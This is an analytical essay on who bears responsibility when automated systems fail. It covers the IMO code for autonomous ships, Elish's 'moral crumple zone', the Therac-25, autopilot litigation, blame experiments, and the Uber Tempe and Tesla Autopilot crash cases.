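An English court dealt with a much worse case, in which the master himself was on watch. Vladimir Motin was alone on the bridge of the container ship Solong when it hit an anchored tanker in March 2025, killing a seaman, Mark Pernia. A jury convicted Motin of manslaughter, and the judge, Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, attributed the death to Motin's gross negligence. He received six years in prison (The Maritime Executive, *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites "Complacency and Arrogance"*, 2026). The death explains much of the difference between the sentences, but Motin's being at the controls presumably does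 too.

### A master who is not on the ship

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for ships that computers or people ashore can operate. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), and can apply to a single automated function on a ship that still has a crew.

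Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), every autonomous ship should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Companies should preserve the master's overriding authority, as they must on an ordinary ship.

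The code also describes what the master and other operators need to use that authority. They should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions and override it. They should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take control. The override should be simple, act immediately and be independent of the system it controls, which would rule out a stop button that depends on that system's software.

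How much say the master has still depends on the decision.

| Decision | Master's part under the code | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting or changing the voyage plan | Checks that it is correct and approves it | In the loop |
| Steering to avoid another ship | Can override the system | On the loop |
| Entering a fallback state when the ship leaves its safe operating limits | Receives an alert | May have no part at that moment |

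A fallback state is a planned condition, such as holding position, that should keep the ship from doing harm until normal operation resumes. The ship needs one because a remote master cannot control it if the link to shore fails.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, working from a late draft, sees a contradiction between calling a ship autonomous and demanding human oversight of it. The contradiction is milder than it looks, because a system that steers around other ships without asking is acting autonomously even if somebody can stop it. The demand that operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome is a more serious difficulty. Decades of research on vigilance suggest that people cannot do this reliably, and the code's chapters on oversight do not specify how long "ample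 time" is. Under the code, companies should design watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but they have to work out how.

### One master, several ships

A ship may have several masters during a voyage but only one at a time. The code has no express rule on whether one master may command several ships at once. The question arises only for ships with nobody on board, because a master should be aboard any ship with people on it.

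The code provides for remote centres that run several ships. Each ship needs its own minimum staffing document, and the centre needs a joint watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state involved (the countries where the ships are registered). If a centre that is approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind its approval. Screens that show alerts for several ships should sort the alerts by ship and let an operator pass some to a colleague.

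It is easier to hand over an alert than to hand over command. When an emergency alarm sounds, the master should be able to take control until the emergency is over, which is difficult if a second ship has an emergency at the same time. Suppose a master commands six ships and each needs the master's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. At least two will need it at once about 3% of the time, or 47 minutes a day. Real demands would overlap more often, since a storm or a network failure can affect the whole fleet.

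According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), governments considered separate provisions on delegating the master's duties and decided they did not need any at this stage. They will need such provisions if companies want to save money by having one master for six ships.

### What the code leaves to governments

The code covers operational responsibility and leaves civil and criminal liability for accidents to other law, as da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. Flag states also decide how many people a ship and its centre need, and whether the international training standards for seafarers apply in full to the people ashore. Coastal states keep some control too. During the negotiations, one country reserved the right to regulate these ships' entry into its waters and raised the possibility of strict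 liability, which applies without proof of fault, for the more autonomous ones.

Norway could try the NCL Salten's captain because he had brought the ship into Norwegian waters and was in the country to face trial. If a remote master in one country grounds a ship registered in a second country on the coast of a third, prosecutors may first have to request the master's extradition.

Governments plan to learn from voluntary use before they make the code binding. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) sets out the timetable:

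- **December 2026:** begin work on a framework for collecting experience with the code.
- **2028:** start developing the mandatory version.
- **By 1 July 2030:** adopt it.
- **1 January 2032:** bring it into force.

Several delegations called the 2032 date for entry into force unrealistic and suggested 2036. Other delegations conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept it. The classification society DNV, which inspects and certifies ships, notes in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that governments can adopt the mandatory code before they finish collecting experience. The code could therefore miss later lessons about the override. Da Luz wants governments to study failed interventions, poor connections and handovers between centres, and not just count voyages without accidents.

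### Undivided command and shrinking control

Keeping one master makes practical sense. People in an emergency need to know whose order to follow. At Überlingen, everyone aboard both aircraft died in a collision after two sources gave conflicting instructions, each sensible on its own. The code therefore allows control from only one place at a time. A single master also has the authority to refuse an owner. If several people shared command, an owner under pressure could turn to whoever was most likely to agree.

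Undivided command also carries risks. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance and dismissed his flight engineer's doubt that the runway was clear. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines have since trained crews to challenge their captains, who still make the final decision. The Überlingen collision is better evidence for a clear order of priority than for putting a human at the top, since the rule that followed gave the collision-avoidance system priority over the controller and left the captain only a narrow exception.

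The objection to keeping a master is about liability. Da Luz describes a "capability gap", in which someone has operational responsibility without real authority. The clearest example is a remote master whose link to the ship has failed. The ship is then in a fallback state that engineers designed, running a supplier's software, but the master is still responsible for its safe operation "at all times".

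The person in command does not have to be the one who pays compensation. The international convention on oil pollution from tankers leaves the master's command intact, but it makes the shipowner liable without proof of fault and generally bars victims from claiming compensation from the crew. Governments could do the same for autonomous ships and reserve criminal charges for things the master could have done, as the court did with the NCL Salten's captain and his key.

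To do that, they will need evidence of what the master could have done. The code asks operators to log enough data to reconstruct the automated and human decisions, but sets a minimum retention period of only 30 days. Investigators would normally secure the data at once after a grounding, but if an override failed without causing harm, the data may be deleted before anyone thinks to look for it.

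## Why is the nearest human blamed when an automated system fails?

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people like a master on land who must answer for a ship they can no longer reach. Engineers design a car's crumple zone to collapse in a crash so that the people inside take less of the force. In Elish's comparison, the operator is the crumple zone and takes the blame, which protects the technology.

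### Elish's argument

Many people share control over an automated system, and most of them are somewhere else when it fails. Designers decide what the machine does and what its displays show, managers set the training and maintenance, and regulators decide what is safe enough. The operator controls what is left. But the rules about responsibility, and the way people explain accidents, are based on the assumption that the person at the controls controls the machine. Elish's main legal example is the US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft. The rule stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over more of the flying.

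She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, although designers and managers are human too. She also finds it contradictory that people regard automation as safer than a human until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to be the safer of the two.

Certification adds to the blame on the nearest human because it can class the machine as having worked correctly. Under US guidance for small aircraft, if the autopilot malfunctions during climb, cruise or descent, the aircraft must stay safe when the pilot waits three seconds after recognising the malfunction before correcting it, or one second during an approach. Suppose an autopilot starts to roll an aircraft gently in cruise while the pilot is reading a chart. The pilot takes fifteen seconds to notice and another five to react,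 and recovers too late. The autopilot has still met its standard. Nobody certified the combination of the autopilot, the display and a pilot reading a chart, so an investigator who looks for the part that fell short finds only the pilot.

This rule counts time from when the pilot recognises the problem, so it leaves out noticing the problem, which is often the hardest step. Elish and Hwang (2015) knew of no study that supported either figure when they wrote *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of responsibility for autopilots.

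Elish applies this argument to Air France 447, but the guidance she cites does not cover airliners, so it illustrates a way of reasoning better than it explains that crash. The 737 MAX fits better because Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots responding quickly. That defence failed once investigators examined it, which shows that a certificate protects a machine's reputation only until someone questions the standard behind it.

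Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. People choose a scapegoat, often knowing that the person isn't really to blame, whereas a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. This can happen when regulations make the pilot responsible, the autopilot has been certified, and a reporter on a deadline relies on both facts. Even if everyone acts honestly, the technology appears faultless and the operator appears to be the defective part. Replacing the operator then seems the natural remedy, but the new operator works with the same display.

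The person blamed need not be the machine's operator. Between 2015 and 2017, Google attributed nearly all the accidents involving its self-driving test cars to other drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have braked or driven slowly when the people behind them did not expect it. This is speculation, and drivers are supposed to leave enough room for the car in front to move unexpectedly. But if one make of car is hit from behind unusually often, its designers have reason to investigate, whoever is legally at fault.

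### Therac-25

Some automated systems fail without producing a moral crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that the Canadian company AECL built to run largely on software. It massively overdosed patients at least six times between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs two of these accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

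On 21 March 1986, the operator there typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed an electron beam. She noticed, changed it to "e", and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. The patient, alone in a shielded room, had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up for help when she restarted the beam. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months after the treatment.

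The operator would have been easy to blame because she had made a typing error, seen an error message and carried on. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, describes the conditions she worked under. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes. The machine stopped so often for harmless reasons that she had become used to it, and another clinic counted about 40 low-dose faults on some days. Her training had also led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible.

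AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anybody. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her to reproduce the malfunction. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and they discovered that the fault appeared when someone edited the prescription quickly, as practised operators do. AECL's engineer again could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

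When the *New York Times* reported the accidents that June, its headline attributed them to a "Computer Mistake". Elish gives several reasons why the operators escaped blame:

- The accidents became public only after people had investigated the cause. In Tyler, Hager had found the fault about ten weeks before the headline.
- The operator could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, except from what patients told her.
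- The Therac-25 did not do what its makers had designed it to do. At Three Mile Island and on Air France 447, Elish argues, the system performed as designed and the accident still happened.

The second reason is overstated, because the operator did see an error message, though a useless one. The third probably matters more. A bug that two people can reproduce at a keyboard gives everyone something other than a person to blame, but a misleading panel light that works as designed does not. It also helped that the operator, unlike the Air France pilots, was alive to explain herself and had a physicist who was willing to listen.

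### Autopilots in court

In 1947, a US military aircraft flew from Newfoundland to England under automatic control. *Time* magazine called its equipment "the Brain" and described the crew playing cards and reading books. Elish and Hwang found that courts still fitted autopilots into existing law with little trouble and seldom held their makers responsible for crashes.

| Case | What happened | Result |
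|---|---|---|
| *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) | A passenger aircraft hit a mountain, allegedly after the crew knocked an unguarded autopilot switch | The autopilot's maker was not liable, because its manual warned of the danger |
| *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968) | An autopilot malfunction caused a violent manoeuvre that injured a passenger | An appeal court overturned a verdict for the airline, which had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable |
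| *Klein v. United States* (1975) | A small aircraft crashed in a jet's wake with its autopilot off | The pilot was at fault, partly for not using the autopilot |
| *Federal Insurance v. Piper* | An engaged autopilot malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disengage it | The aircraft's maker was liable |

Elish and Hwang call the operator a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for what the whole system did. These cases only partly support that description. The pilot in *Klein* was flying by hand and had full control. In *Nelson*, the party facing liability was an airline, not a powerless individual. The cases are better evidence that autopilot makers rarely pay, which aviation lawyers confirmed to Elish and Hwang. One reason is that crashes tend to destroy evidence of a malfunction. Makers also settle some claims without admitting fault, so court judgments alone don't show how often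 they pay.

Accident reports fit the claim better. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed soon after take-off in 1934, investigators named pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. They also found that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without finding out how much fuel it used.

### What people do when they hand out blame

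Nobody can rerun a real accident with a machine in the pilot's place, but psychologists can make that change in an invented story and compare how people react. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes experiments of this kind with almost 5,000 people, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020.

In most of the stories, a car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first one's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine, and the car always killed a pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and had caused it. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more. In the first study, that driver's rating was about 64 points higher than the other's, and it made little difference which of them was human.

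When both drivers erred, the main driver by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to swerve, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine. A machine that drove badly scored 68 when another machine supervised it, but 57 for the same driving when a human did.

The gap between human and machine was much smaller in a more realistic test, in which 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population read mock newspaper articles about such crashes. They rated the human's blame only 2.6 points above the machine's, which was about 66 out of 100. This result supports a weaker claim than Elish's, because participants blamed the machine too.

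Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people make allowances for automation's effects on drivers. They analysed answers from 238 of the 250 licensed drivers they recruited. Each participant read one of five versions of a story in which a car drove itself for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and told the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. In one version the driver had been watching the road throughout, and in the other four the driver had been distracted, briefly or for longer, by the car's entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

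Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them any less. The driver's responsibility score was roughly 65 points above the car's and 56 above the manufacturer's. Drivers whose minds had drifted to dinner were blamed about as much as drivers who had chosen to look for a podcast. Beckers and colleagues think a driver's share of responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, and by that standard the participants judged the drivers unfairly.

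Participants rated how far each party was "responsible for the accident", a phrase the researchers deliberately left broad. Many cited the driver's duties, noting that the manual tells drivers to supervise and that this driver had chosen to use the car. Those are good reasons for holding someone formally responsible but much weaker reasons for thinking that the driver could have prevented the crash, and a single score cannot separate the two judgments. Most participants had also rarely or never driven such a car.

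People blame a human more for a machine's mistake if the human could have taken control, even if that option went unused. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, compared otherwise identical machines with and without a manual mode. In one of its experiments, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic. Participants condemned the owner more, and held the manufacturer less liable, if the owner could have chosen to drive. The same thing happened in stories about a robot surgeon, an AI that read X-rays and an AI that picked shares. Even with a manual mode, however, participants held the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the human.

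People blame the nearest human even when that human is themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. They read about a two-member team that had mishandled loan applications at a bank, with nothing to show who was at fault. In the last study, participants who imagined being on the team gave themselves 56 out of 100 points for responsibility if their teammate was an AI and 45 if it was human. The researchers attribute this difference to a belief that an AI has little freedom to act otherwise. They did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

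### Results that point the other way

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. Their two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, described crashes in which either a human or a machine was driving alone. In a separate experiment, 967 American trial judges also assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for the same accident.

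Franklin and colleagues also found that people made allowances for difficulty. In the second study, drivers of both kinds averaged about 73 points for a mistake in a simple situation and 47 for one in a complex situation. People apparently accept more readily that a busy junction is hard for a driver than that supervising a machine is hard.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no bias towards blaming either humans or machines. Their three studies, with 628 participants, described humans and machines acting independently of each other in driving, medicine and war. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

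These results are easier to reconcile if one looks at the job that each story gave the human.

| Experiment | The human's job | Who got the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | None, when the machine drives | The machine, more than a human driving alone |
| Meier and colleagues | Acts independently of the machine | Whoever broke a norm |
| Awad's team, one mistake | Drives or supervises | Whoever made the mistake |
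| Awad's team, two mistakes | Drives or supervises | The human, more than the machine |
| Beckers and colleagues | Supervises and must take over | Mostly the human |

A machine that drives alone has no human beside it to take the blame, and two independent agents can each answer for their own conduct. But if a human's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, every harmful mistake looks like two, one by the machine and one by the human who missed it. This is unfair to a nominal operator, because failing to intervene is a mistake only if the operator could have intervened. The second driver in Awad's stories could have swerved, but Beckers's participants blamed the driver even though they doubted that the driver could have coped.

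This explanation comes after the fact, and the experiments differ in other ways too. Arnestad and colleagues come closest to testing it, because they changed only whether the human could have taken over. The form of the question can also affect blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research on AI that seems human, in which people blamed the company less when they had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. The question's form cannot explain why Awad's and Beckers's participants blamed humans more, since both groups gave separate ratings.

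### What overseers feel

An organisation that wants an overseer to take responsibility may also want to stop them from choosing badly. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects how responsible they feel. Its 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. In each, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. Its advice was reliable until the last video, in which every action led to a crash. The participants then rated their own responsibility.

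People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The rating of the developer's responsibility did not change, so people who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible instead.

No participant could have saved the drone in the last video, whichever options they had, but they did not know this. Their sense of responsibility depended on whether they seemed to have a choice, and a second button was enough to give that impression. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, such as one sensible action and one absurd one, so that overseers feel responsible without being able to affect much. The option to reject everything was already a pseudo-choice, since it could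 not save the drone, and people used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

People restricted to one action made better and faster decisions than the rest, but people with two actions to choose from did no better than people with six. So in this task, the human added nothing to safety that the AI could not have provided alone. However, the participants were novices overseeing an imaginary drone, and an expert might have caught errors that they could not.

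### Negligent operators

Some operators are careless. The second officer of the NCL Salten fell asleep alone on watch, although the captain could easily have switched on the alarm that might have woken him. A driver who reads the news on a motorway chooses to do so. If the idea of the moral crumple zone covers these people, it excuses anyone who works with a computer.

Elish's concept does not cover distracted drivers, at least for the things they could control. A driver had full control over whether to start reading, but much less over how fast they could react when the automation failed. It is fair to blame them for the slow reaction because it followed from the earlier choice. Dinerstein connects the manual-mode experiments to a similar legal principle, *actio libera in causa*, under which a drunk driver cannot plead that they were too drunk to avoid the crash. The principle partly supports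 the participants who blamed distracted drivers. It is much harder to apply to drivers whose minds wandered, or who watched the road throughout and still failed, because they had chosen only to use the automation, which the manufacturer had sold them for that purpose.

An operator's negligence does not reduce anyone else's. If a company designs a job that demands hours of unbroken attention, a lapse can be both the operator's fault and a foreseeable result of the design. Similarly, we fine drivers for speeding, but because speeding is foreseeable, we also expect road engineers to install crash barriers.

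### Telling misplaced blame from shared fault

Testing other qualified operators in the same situation can help show whether the operator was at fault. Suppose investigators put 20 of them through a reconstruction of the accident, with the same displays and alarms and no warning. If 18 recover, the original operator bears some responsibility, but a different operator probably would not have helped if only two do. Casner's pilots had trouble with failed airspeed readings, which suggests that the Air France crew was not unusually bad. Such tests tend to overstate how well operators would perform in a real emergency, though, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

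Investigators can also compare how different machines respond to the same operator mistake. The Therac-25 provides a rare real example, because an older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error. Leveson and Turner describe how new students at the University of Chicago blew the Therac-20's fuses, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of correcting their typing. These corrections could not overdose a patient, because the Therac-20 had separate circuits that kept the beam off. In the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software for that protection, and similar corrections at the keyboard killed two people in Texas. This is strong evidence that the difference in outcome came from the machine's design rather than the typing.

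Judging whether blame is misplaced requires evidence about the manufacturer and the managers as well as the operator. Blame is shared rather than misplaced if they also receive a share that fits what they knew and could have changed. That can take years. Boeing, Airbus and Air France all eventually faced serious consequences, and Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident. Some of them may be temporary, though by the time they end the operator may have lost a job or a licence.

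Elish chose her two main accidents because they illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. A fairer test would cover every serious airline accident over a decade or so. One group of experts would rate how much control each party had, without knowing whom anyone had blamed. Another would record who was blamed in the first week's headlines and the official findings, and who was eventually penalized. If operators consistently got more blame than their control warranted and manufacturers got less, Elish would be right about aviation. If both got too much, people might just want someone to blame.

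## Whom do courts hold responsible when the human was a backup?

Participants in an experiment can spread blame over a driver, a car and its manufacturer. A criminal court can only convict or acquit whoever prosecutors have charged, so much depends on whom they charge. A civil jury can divide responsibility among several parties, including people who are not in the courtroom. This partly explains why two American crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla, had such different legal outcomes for the companies.

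### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a trained operator, was alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

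| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
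| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The system detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

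Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake, to avoid violent stops for hazards that did not exist. In an emergency that called for harder braking, the system waited a second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. It gave no alert when that second began, so an operator who was not watching the road did not know it had started, and one who was watching would not have needed it. If the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, it slowed gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

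The Volvo's factory emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

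The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or softened it. It calculated that such an operator could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend 243 feet from the crash site. That estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which leaves roughly 2.7 seconds. The average takeover in driving experiments takes about that long, but Uber required its operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Even braking slightly too late would have made the impact much slower.

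The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages.

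### The case against Vasquez

The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), concluded without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She also thought the video of the crash was probably misleading, and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Clearing Uber removed Maricopa's conflict of interest, so she returned the case.

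Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as Houck recounts in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

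### Personal fault or a badly designed job

The case for holding Vasquez personally at fault rests mainly on her own choices. Uber banned phone use in its test cars. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and that she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road.

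Her lawyers disputed this account, saying that she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told NTSB investigators that she was using the car's tablet and had put her own phone in her purse, but the tablet's data showed that she was not using it. If her lawyers were right, Uber's own software distracted her, which would make the company look worse, but she would still have looked away from the road for about five seconds at 44 mph.

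The case against Uber begins with its decision to remove the second operator from its test cars. One operator had watched the road while the other logged events. About five months before the crash, after a new tablet had made logging easier, Uber switched to one operator per car, which allowed it to run more cars. The change also removed the person most likely to notice a colleague using a phone. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked those of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times.

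The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Visual Expert, a human factors website, argues that the board contradicted its own analysis when it named her as the main cause. The two findings are compatible, since a typical lapse can still cause a crash. But if most operators behaved as she did, it would be unfair to treat her as unusually careless.

Uber could have made a reasonable estimate of how many operators broke its phone rule by watching a random sample of the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, although it seldom checked. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so perhaps only a minority used their phones, or perhaps Uber caught only a small share of those who did. At a trial, an estimate from the recordings would have been some of the best evidence for either side.

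When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Most of these protections were old practice or standard equipment, so Uber could probably have had them before the crash.

Both sides therefore have a good case. Vasquez had real control over the car until about a second before the impact, but she was not using it. Uber had made one person's attention almost the only protection for a pedestrian its software misidentified. Houck cites the engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that it is dangerous to tell backup drivers a car drives itself while expecting them to react instantly to some failures. That is a fair criticism of Uber's silent one-second delay, although Vasquez would have had several seconds to react if she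 had been watching.

A criminal process that examined only her part in open court is harder to defend. When prosecutors charged her, Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported safety advocates' objection that her employer, the carmaker and the road's designer would escape responsibility. Polk may have had good grounds for clearing Uber, because linking the death to decisions that several managers made over many months is much harder than showing that one person looked away. But Polk did not explain her decision, so nobody can tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that she could not prove a crime.

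### A private driver on Autopilot

Unlike Vasquez, Kevin Aziz Riad had not been hired or trained to supervise a machine. On 29 December 2019 his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot engaged, left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter. According to Newsday, this was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using a partly automated system.

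A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel. This is weak evidence that Riad was paying attention, since he did not brake for the light. He pleaded no contest in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to two years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

Vasquez was paid to watch the road and Riad had bought a product he was expected to watch, but the criminal law treated both as drivers. Neither went to prison. The judges may have made some allowance for the automation, but courts also often give lighter sentences to people who do not contest the charges. Both cases ended without a trial, so other drivers can learn little from them about how far automation can reduce their guilt.

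### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a dark two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The following facts, mostly undisputed, come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

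McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later acknowledged that stopping at signs was his job. He also acknowledged that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes about 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the car had no defect, that the company had given extensive warnings and that McGee alone caused the injuries. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a notice that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

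Some testimony from the plaintiffs' experts helped Tesla. They conceded that McGee could have sped up and been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. One admitted that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left the phone alone if he had not had Autopilot.

The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot had given McGee the confidence to look away. He knew the car was not self-driving, but he thought it would stop for a parked car. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had misled drivers by calling the system Autopilot. The promotional video with the "legal reasons" caption was part of the court record, although there was no evidence that McGee had seen it. Tesla warned in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it let drivers turn the feature on elsewhere, including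 the road where McGee crashed.

Their most damaging evidence was McGee's driving record. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he had been inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered a second. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. A longer lockout was technically possible. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars for a software update that could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly misused it.

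This evidence means that Tesla cannot treat McGee's inattention as a surprise, because the company had a warning about him almost every four days. It does not prove that a lockout would have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee might have reached for his phone anyway.

### A third of the blame

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Newsio (2025) puts the total damages at $329 million, of which $200 million was punitive, meaning that it was intended to punish Tesla. Tesla's bill works out as follows:

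- **Compensation:** 33% of $129 million, or about $43 million.
- **Punitive damages:** the full $200 million, because the jury imposed them on Tesla alone.
- **Total:** about $243 million.

The company had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

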